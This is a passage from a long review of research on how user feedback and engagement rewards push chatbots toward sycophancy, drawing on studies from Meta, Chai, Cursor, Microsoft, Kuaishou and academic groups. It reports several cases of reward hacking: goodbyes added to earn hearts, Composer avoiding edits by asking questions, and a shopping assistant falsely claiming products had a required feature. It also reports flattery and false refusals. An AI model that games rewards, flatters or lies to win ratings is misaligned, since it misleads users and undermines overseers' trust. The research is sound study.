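People therefore preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Sharma and colleagues had earlier analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but some of that preference was probably for answers that agreed with users who were right.

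The team concludes that these data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. That conclusion is fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but less so for Chatbot Arena. The preference for agreement there was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the stakes were high. Chatbot Arena is also the most like a product's own feedback of the three datasets, because its voters are ordinary users of an open website. The team did not train a model on these choices, so it did not measure how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

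The second study replaced human raters with an AI judge. The researchers searched thousands of values and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They asked a model to write scoring instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

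They then trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and kept growing, from 1.1 percentage points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. When the team picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. A company that replaces user ratings with AI judges can therefore still train its model towards agreement if it describes kindness carelessly.

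In the third study, the team gave 14 existing models the SycoDrift messages, with and without personal information about the user, and did no training.

| Information before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.4 |
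| A long conversation with this user or a different one, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about science and coding only | −1.5 |

A profile of someone else made little difference, so adding a description of a person doesn't by itself explain the increase. Because the people are fictional and the messages invite sycophancy, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to personal information, not how often sycophancy occurs in real use.

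A user profile can make a model more agreeable before anyone has rated an answer, and Williams and colleagues showed that training on ratings can then teach a model to use such a profile against the people most likely to reward it. But profiles raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 percentage points in GPT-4o Mini and by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus, so a developer can give a model personal information without making it much more sycophantic.

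## Live experiments on Meta's chatbots and other products

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model might learn to please people in ways that harm them, but not how much this happens in a real product, where a company also trains its model to be helpful and safe. A few companies have published experiments on their own users that help to answer that question, although each chose what to measure and publish.

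### Chai's early experiment with engagement

Chai runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to keep those people talking. For each message, their chatbot wrote several replies, usually four, and a reward model picked the one to send. They trained the reward model on users' behaviour and left the chatbot unchanged.

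They compared three reward models over 30 days, giving each its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

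The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A user may keep typing because a conversation is going badly, while one who gets a good reply may leave satisfied and come back another day. Companies count both conversation length and retention as engagement, but Chai would have chosen a different chatbot depending on which it used.

Star ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points). One that predicted ratings of at least three stars, and so helped avoid replies that users disliked, raised conversation length by 9.8%.

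Engagement also depended on more than what the chatbot wrote. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. Their paper is a rough draft, with placeholders for some figures, and they did not examine whether longer conversations benefited anyone.

### Training Meta's assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues went further and used predicted approval to train the model itself. They collected a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot and trained a reward model to predict which ones had received a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers over-represented responses with hearts, making them 10% of the training data.

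They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, they weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. They weighted predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not score the model's answers to the prompts used for predicted hearts.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The heart figures below come from this live test, while the helpfulness, safety and refusal figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

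| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well established, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every message as independent. One person can send many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

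Han and colleagues summarize the results as an increase of up to 28% that maintained helpfulness and safety. This summary is too favorable to the version that achieved the 28%, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. But if the scores translate into choices in the usual way, an expert would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. For the version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%, so a small weight reduced helpfulness only slightly.

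The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. Predicted hearts and safety tended to conflict because the reward model was biased against refusals. The researchers tried to filter out the data behind this bias, but that helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

The "bye" figures are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often send a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye. When one user greeted the chatbot mid-conversation, a high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was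 typing gibberish.

Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending, and a question keeps it going. In one example, a user said that their day was going badly. The original version's reply ended with a question about what was on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher predicted score ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

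But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. They rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages, which would add only about 2% to the number of hearts even if every additional goodbye earned hearts at twice the average rate. Han and colleagues think most of the gain came from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer answer may be a better one. Flattery is also hard to tell from support in these conversations, though, and the team did not test for sycophancy.

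The live test also could not have shown whether the answers became less accurate, because it measured only hearts. The team found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

A company that released whichever version won the A/B test would have chosen the weight of 0.3. Han and colleagues thought 0.1 was a better balance, because they had a separate helpfulness score and had read enough conversations to notice the goodbyes. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts in future training only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This should still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

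### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues describe a longer series of experiments on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. They built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, releasing the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. They ran a seven-day A/B test on each of these eight, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

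Seven of the eight increased both engagement breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. New features contributed to some of these gains. For example, version 10 could send unrequested pictures, which helped raise breadth by 2.1% over version 9.

The main reward came from a preference model. Nie and colleagues paid trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and trained the model on their choices. They considered user data too noisy for training this model, even after heavy filtering. They also trained smaller models to predict user actions, such as clicking thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, and tested these predictions as additional rewards.

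Version 12 was the failure. Before each release, the team calculated a win rate, how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on conversations from user traffic, which looked like the best result so far, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

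The team concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards answers that the reward model overrated. It now treats a very high win rate, or a large difference between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and sets a ceiling of 65%.

The 65% ceiling is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failure and a few successes. It limits only how fast the model changes. If each version beats the last 60% of the time and the advantages add up, the fifth successor would beat the original about 88% of the time. The ceiling also addresses only one problem, a reward model that predicts engagement badly. If flattery does make people use a product more, a flattering version could stay under the ceiling and then pass the live test.

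Nie and colleagues also found four biases that make user clicks unsuitable as a direct reward. Two come from the timing of clicks. One favours final answers over clarifying questions, and the other rewards closing pleasantries. The third is that the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down varies between kinds of conversation. A reward model can therefore predict clicks fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, such as a romantic role-play or a request for an image. The fourth is that the reward model gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest answer.

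The last two biases can make a reward model look better than it is. It may predict clicks accurately across many conversations but help little in choosing between two answers to the same message, because the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for both.

After these findings and the failure of version 12, the team stopped using predicted clicks as a direct reward, though the paper doesn't specify which rewards were used to train version 12. It kept two predictions, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help rank possible training answers. Existing models generate several answers to a message, the reward models rank them, and the team trains the next version to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. The predictions therefore influence which answers the new model imitates, but training doesn't keep adjusting the model's own answers to raise them.

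This reduces the pressure from clicks but doesn't remove it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model that only imitated the highest-rated conversations also learned harmful behaviour, though more slowly. Meta's main reward still came from annotators who judged how engaging a reply was, and the A/B tests still measured engagement.

### How far the process corrected itself

Nie and colleagues claim that their process corrects itself, because a fault that appears in one version usually fades within the next few. They tracked twelve measures of the model's answers, using fixed rules and AI judges. Two of their main examples are emojis and false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request.

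Emojis became much more common in versions 11 and 12. The team changed its guidelines for annotators and its training data, and later versions used fewer. But version 11 had increased engagement depth by 18.2%, so users' behaviour did not indicate a problem when the increase in emojis began. Version 15 still used emojis in more than three times as many answers as version 1. Whether the later reduction was a correction depends on how many emojis Meta wanted, which the paper does not state.

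False refusals are a better example, because refusing to answer a harmless question is clearly a mistake. They peaked at more than 30% of internal test conversations in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%. In conversations from user traffic, the rate fell from over 20% to under 5% over the project. However, versions 5 and 6 came before the public launch, so the company's own testing, not public feedback, exposed the peak.

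The team also fixed the model's tendency to answer in English when people wrote in Hindi, which happened often. The reward model made this worse by favouring English answers, so more training against it would not have solved the problem. Engineers collected failures from live conversations, gathered new comparisons to correct the reward model, and cut the failure rate on a hard set of test cases from 75% to 1.5%.

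In each case, someone had decided to count the fault. Nie and colleagues state this condition, writing that faults resolve when "comprehensive monitoring is maintained". Their twelve measures included positive sentiment, but not flattery, agreement with false claims or emotional reliance on a character. Positive sentiment rose from about 45% of answers to 60%, which the team counted as an improvement, but the figure doesn't separate welcome warmth from flattery.

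Neither Meta team's A/B tests measured accuracy or whether users were better off, but Nie and colleagues also ran standard academic tests offline. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On a broad knowledge test, it scored 79.5%, compared with Llama's 83.6%. These losses would show up in a measure of engagement only if users minded them, and people may not mind if a fictional character is bad at mathematics.

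Habits can also persist from one version to the next without being rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model copying the style of the conversation so far, part of which an earlier version wrote. A reward for cheerful wording could have had a similar effect.

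Training on conversations with the latest version increased engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older versions, which favors frequent updates. But those conversations also contain the latest version's habits, so training on them can reinforce those habits. The team now removes repetitive phrases and broken formatting from the conversations before training, which works only for habits it has already noticed.

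### Kuaishou's case for direct signals

Some engineers think the problem lies in the reward model, and that companies should train on what users actually do. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, argues that a recommender can learn to exploit errors in a reward model, which is known as reward hacking. It argues that using real behaviour reduces this risk because behaviour directly reflects users' preferences.

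OneRec chooses videos for the 400 million people who use Kuaishou's apps each day. Its direct reward depends mainly on how long a person watches. Because people spend more time on longer videos, the system compares each viewing with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. Viewings in roughly the top quarter count as successes, an explicit dislike counts as a failure, and training ignores the rest.

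In a live comparison on the main Kuaishou app, training directly on these signals increased time spent in the app by 0.299% over the previous system, and training on a reward model increased it by 0.269%. On the Lite version, the gains were 0.213% and 0.163%. The reward model did much better on other measures. On the main app, it raised comments by 15.5%, compared with 0.9% for training directly on the signals, and forwarded videos by 12.0%, compared with 0.8%.

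The team considers time spent in the app the most important measure, so it judges direct signals to be better. But the direct reward came mostly from watch time, while the reward model combined several goals. Each method improved what it was trained to improve. The comparison measured engagement, not reward hacking, so a system that kept people watching against their better judgement would also have scored well.

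The argument is partly right, because removing the reward model removes its prediction errors, which probably caused the failure of Meta's version 12. But what people do can still differ from what is good for them, and even their behaviour needs interpretation, as the adjustment for video length shows. When the new system handled every request from a group of users in a further test, views of videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% on the main app. Measuring time spent in the app would not reveal that loss, at least at first.

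This pressure can also shape a chatbot's output more than a recommender's, because a chatbot can write new praise for each user's idea, while a recommender chooses among existing videos.

### Feedback from programmers

Coding assistants are a fairer test of live feedback because programmers can check the work. If an edit breaks the program, the user is likely to undo it or complain, even if the assistant explained it politely. Jackson and colleagues based Cursor's frequent retraining of its Composer model on these reactions, which usually come within an hour of an edit.

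In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both measures are closer to the product's purpose than a heart reaction is, but the gains are modest and Cursor published no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

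Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Part of its score depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Engineers noticed this on a monitoring chart and changed the reward.

Meta's hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions. In both cases the model responded to details of the scoring, such as when people tend to click or which responses escape a penalty. The difference is unlikely to mean that programmers like questions much more than Meta's users do.

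Composer's questions only partly support Jackson and colleagues' view that each hack works as a bug report. A clarifying question seems reasonable to the user who receives it, and the problem became obvious only when engineers looked at the overall rate. Reward hacking also occurs without user feedback. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 developed unexpected hacks on artificial tasks, where automated tests supplied the reward.

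A coding assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a live test of a filter that hides code suggestions the user seems unlikely to want. Users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but the assistant completed a smaller share of their code, which a company tracking only acceptance rate would have missed.

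Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) is the most detailed published account of how to combine such measures. Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. Microsoft's engineers tracked how many suggestions users accepted, dismissed or ignored, and how many of the accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. For the reward, they used an AI judge's score for each suggestion rather than using clicks directly. They revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds to bring its judgments closer to what users had accepted and dismissed.

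Even these measures depend heavily on the product around the model. One new model increased dismissals by 12.2% when the engineers changed nothing else. After they also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, the same model produced 10.1% fewer dismissals than the system it was replacing. In a separate test with the model unchanged, dismissals fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored. A developer who used dismissals as a reward could end up training the model to compensate for an annoying interface.

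Good A/B results did not guarantee a good model either. In one round of tests, two candidates met all of Microsoft's numerical criteria, including those for the live experiment. Staff then tested them further and found that they interrupted too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. Microsoft held them back and kept working, whereas OpenAI had released HH despite its testers' doubts.

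The engineers turned the faults they had found into a set of 19 test cases for later candidates. The first model they shipped passed all 19. The next one passed 18, failing a case of duplicated code that every candidate in that phase failed. After more testing, they judged the effect on users to be small and released the model anyway because its completions were more accurate.

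## Experiments on what people approve of now and later

Meta's and Cursor's live experiments compared versions that differed in many ways, so they can't show how much users like sycophancy. In the laboratory, researchers can vary only a chatbot's sycophancy and ask people what they think of its advice. Three research groups have done this and disagree about whether people want more sycophancy, largely because each group compared sycophancy with a different alternative.

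### Approval compared with disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that agreed with either the person or the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

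The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
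| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated sycophantic replies higher and trusted their source more, even though these replies made them less willing to apologize or change. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

These judgements about the conflict did not change with the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, or with whether participants were told that a human or an AI had written it. Participants had less trust in a reply they were told an AI had written, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect people from flattery.

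The live experiment is weaker evidence that people prefer flattery to candour. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. They had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved well. For those participants the critical chatbot was the inaccurate one, and they might have preferred the approving chatbot because the criticism was undeserved.

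Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot to compare with, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval. The first two experiments partly avoid this problem because the forum's verdict is a standard independent of the participants' ratings, but those participants only imagined the conflict.

### Approval compared with neutral advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validating language. The sycophantic version actively supported the user's views, and a third version challenged them.

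In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and had a short conversation with each version, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity.

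This is a clear preference, but 45.4% of participants wanted something else. A company that released only the most popular version would give all of those participants a more sycophantic assistant than they would have chosen.

The team then tested whether the appeal wears off. For three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had four conversations a week with one of the three versions. The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where automatic approval could do harm. Throughout the study, people who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time.

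Meanwhile, they became less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They still preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from the chatbot, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. Ratings of the chatbot could not have shown the drop in satisfaction, because the drop was in how people felt about their friends and family.

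The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the team had registered that measure in advance only as exploratory. Several other feared effects did not appear. People in the sycophantic and neutral groups spent about the same amount of time with others, felt about equally understood by them and were about equally willing to admit the limits of their own knowledge. Sycophancy had no distinct effect on emotional well-being either.

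Another experiment, with 1,099 people, found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict, compared with a neutral one, did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues came from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty, although the two teams measured different things.

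If people still like a sycophantic chatbot after three weeks, asking them about their satisfaction later may not expose the problem, which OpenAI attributed to relying too much on short-term feedback. However, Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to keep coming back, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tired of the chatbot and left.

### A typical chatbot compared with a more sycophantic one

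The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a paper by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or what tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Most of the decisions affected how much money participants received.

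Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version. If people had taken such one-sided advice at face value, those who started with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart. Of the 249 experts the economists surveyed, 82% predicted this divergence.

The ordinary chatbot instead brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the groups was about the same as with no chatbot. Extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the moderating effect but did not make people's choices more extreme.

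Participants did not value the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again for a later task. The more sycophantic version reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the figure by 5.6 points.

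Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask whether participants had noticed the sycophancy. They suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its support. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more after talking to the ordinary chatbot. If this explanation is right, an update that suddenly makes a chatbot more sycophantic would mislead users most at first, before they learn to discount the extra praise.

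The three groups' results are compatible if users' approval rises with sycophancy up to a point and then levels off or falls. People preferred approving responses to condemning ones, and a smaller majority preferred them to neutral or challenging advice. But when the chatbot already took their side, they didn't want it to do so more strongly. User feedback would then push a blunt model towards flattery, but not indefinitely.

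Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be near the level of sycophancy users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. Sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024. This is some reassurance about drift, but it also means user feedback may do little to reduce the sycophancy models already have.

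The level of sycophancy people prefer probably varies by subject, too. Someone who can earn money by estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to want accurate advice, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could be more harmful in conflicts between people or in politics. OpenAI's HH version is another reason for caution, because test users preferred it to a less flattering model, though they may have liked it for other reasons.

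### Whether users can recognize sycophancy

People who dislike sycophancy can complain about it only if they recognize it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The resulting scale has eight statements covering three traits: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement about the conversation.

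Readers easily distinguished chatbots that researchers had told to flatter the user from those told to challenge the user, rating the flattering ones as more sycophantic by 2.32 standard deviations in one sample of 291 people and 1.57 in another of 295. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen flattering chatbot would get a higher sycophancy score than a challenging one about 95% of the time in the first sample and 87% in the second.

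But readers objected to only one of the three traits. The table shows each trait's correlation with trust in the chatbot and with wanting to use it, and each cell gives the results for both samples. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect opposite.

| Trait | Trust | Wanting to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
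| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, +0.02 | +0.01, +0.07 |
| Excitement | +0.24, +0.25 | +0.29, +0.32 |

These correlations suggest that complaints and poor ratings would stop a chatbot from grovelling but not from agreeing with users. An enthusiastic chatbot that never questions its user could do well on both measures. The praise that users mocked in April 2025 was obvious grovelling, which may be why they noticed it so quickly. Still, these are only correlations from readers who had no personal stake in the advice.

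People seem to be worse at judging their own conversations. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic and critical chatbots objective about equally often. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered its source more objective, so the people it misled most may be the least likely to report it.

People can also notice that a chatbot supports them without seeing this as a fault. After three weeks, participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues correctly reported that the sycophantic version had validated them more and challenged them less, yet they had given it high ratings.

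Being able to test the advice doesn't always help. In an experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a chatbot to find faults in machine-learning programs. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they did poorly on the task. Most participants did not notice the sycophancy. Experienced programmers might have caught the same mistakes, so experts' complaints about a coding assistant may reveal faults that beginners never report.

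Developers can measure uncritical agreement without waiting for complaints, and separately from whether users like it. Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply their scale to 838 conversations, and all three separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones even more clearly than people had. The chatbots were at opposite extremes, so this doesn't show that the models could detect a slight increase in uncritical agreement between two versions of a chatbot.

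### Ratings after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people for their opinion after they know how the advice turned out. Waiting for real consequences takes time, and letting people suffer them for the sake of training data may be unethical. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistants earned similar ratings at first but very different ones later, therefore simulated the consequences during training. Their method works as follows:

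1. An assistant advises a simulated customer, who cannot see all the details of the products.
2. The customer chooses a product or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks a required feature.
4. Another simulated judgement compares two such interactions, taking the outcomes into account.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of advice that won.

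Without the third step, the customer's rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The one trained with hindsight said that none did, because a false claim would earn a poor rating once the customer discovered the truth.

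The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to remove this reward for lying, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. But its mistakes can still distort training. If it wrongly predicted that village cafés usually succeed, it would reward an assistant for praising the café plan.

Besides asking for satisfaction ratings, Liang and colleagues scored how well each decision served the buyer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. In their experiment with real people, those using the assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than if they had all bought nothing, while those using the assistant trained with hindsight averaged +0.43.

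For that assistant, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen, but for the hindsight-trained assistant they did. This somewhat supports Mowshowitz's proposal to use ratings to assess models but not to train them.

Hindsight training also helped slightly beyond shopping. On a test of sycophancy where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667.

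Shopping suits the method unusually well because a product either has the required feature or doesn't. It would be much harder to simulate whether an apology will save a friendship. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. In their experiment with people, participants who bought nothing also received no new information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have received lower ratings later. A company that used only buyers' regrets as feedback could end up with an overly cautious assistant.

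### Running the test for longer

Companies saw short-term and long-term results conflict well before chatbots. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that returns worse results. People search more at first because they haven't found what they want, but more of them eventually abandon the service.

Google had a similar problem with ads. Showing more of them could raise revenue in a short A/B test, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls this "ads blindness". Running the test for months doesn't measure it well, because seasonal changes and other updates to the system can hide a small change in users' habits.

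In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how Google isolated the effect of users learning to ignore ads. Suppose one group sees twice as many ads as another for three months, and then both see the normal number during what the researchers call a post-period. If the first group clicks on a smaller share of ads than the second in the post-period, its members must have learned to ignore them, since both groups are seeing the same number of ads.

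A post-period gives no results until the main experiment is over, so Google added a comparison that it could make every day. Each day, it showed the larger number of ads to a new random sample of people who usually saw fewer, and compared their clicks with those of people who had been seeing the larger number all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so a difference in their clicks reflected what they had experienced before.

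Google found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen, and it built a model to predict the long-term effect from short-term measurements. In 2011, it changed its ad ranking to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business.

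The method is slow and expensive, though. Each experiment usually lasted about three months and added only one data point to the predictive model. The researchers also found the effects of user interface changes much harder to predict than the effects of ad changes.

To study flattery, a chatbot company could give one group of users a flattering version for three months and another group a candid version, then give everyone the candid one during a post-period. If the first group rated the candid answers lower than the second group did, the company would know that flattery had changed what people expected from advice. In an ordinary A/B test, the company would count the same change in taste as evidence for the flattering version.

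Chatbots also change too quickly to test every update this way, because a three-month experiment would often outlast the version it was testing. A company would need to run occasional long experiments, as Google did, to learn which early measurements predict later harm.

Longer tests helped Google because people who clicked on a poor ad could see that it had wasted their time, and they changed their behaviour. But people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks did not learn to rate it lower. If a company extended its A/B test but still measured only ratings and return visits, it might only become more confident in releasing the flattering version. It would also have to measure effects outside the product, such as users' satisfaction with their friends or whether the café broke even.

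## What ratings in real conversation logs reward

Companies seldom learn what happens to users after a conversation ends, but they have logs of what people asked, how the assistant replied and, in a small share of cases, whether the user clicked thumbs-up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used logs from Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?* to study how people rate conversations in which the assistant may be taking over their judgement.

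### Three ways to lose one's own judgement

The team calls a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A log rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the team mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. Doctors have similar potential to disempower their patients, who depend on them for treatment and information, but it does harm only if the doctor misuses it.

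The table's example of a user having trouble with their partner comes from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column counts conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms, after hearing one side, that the partner is manipulative | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 |
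| Value judgement | Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | Claude drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

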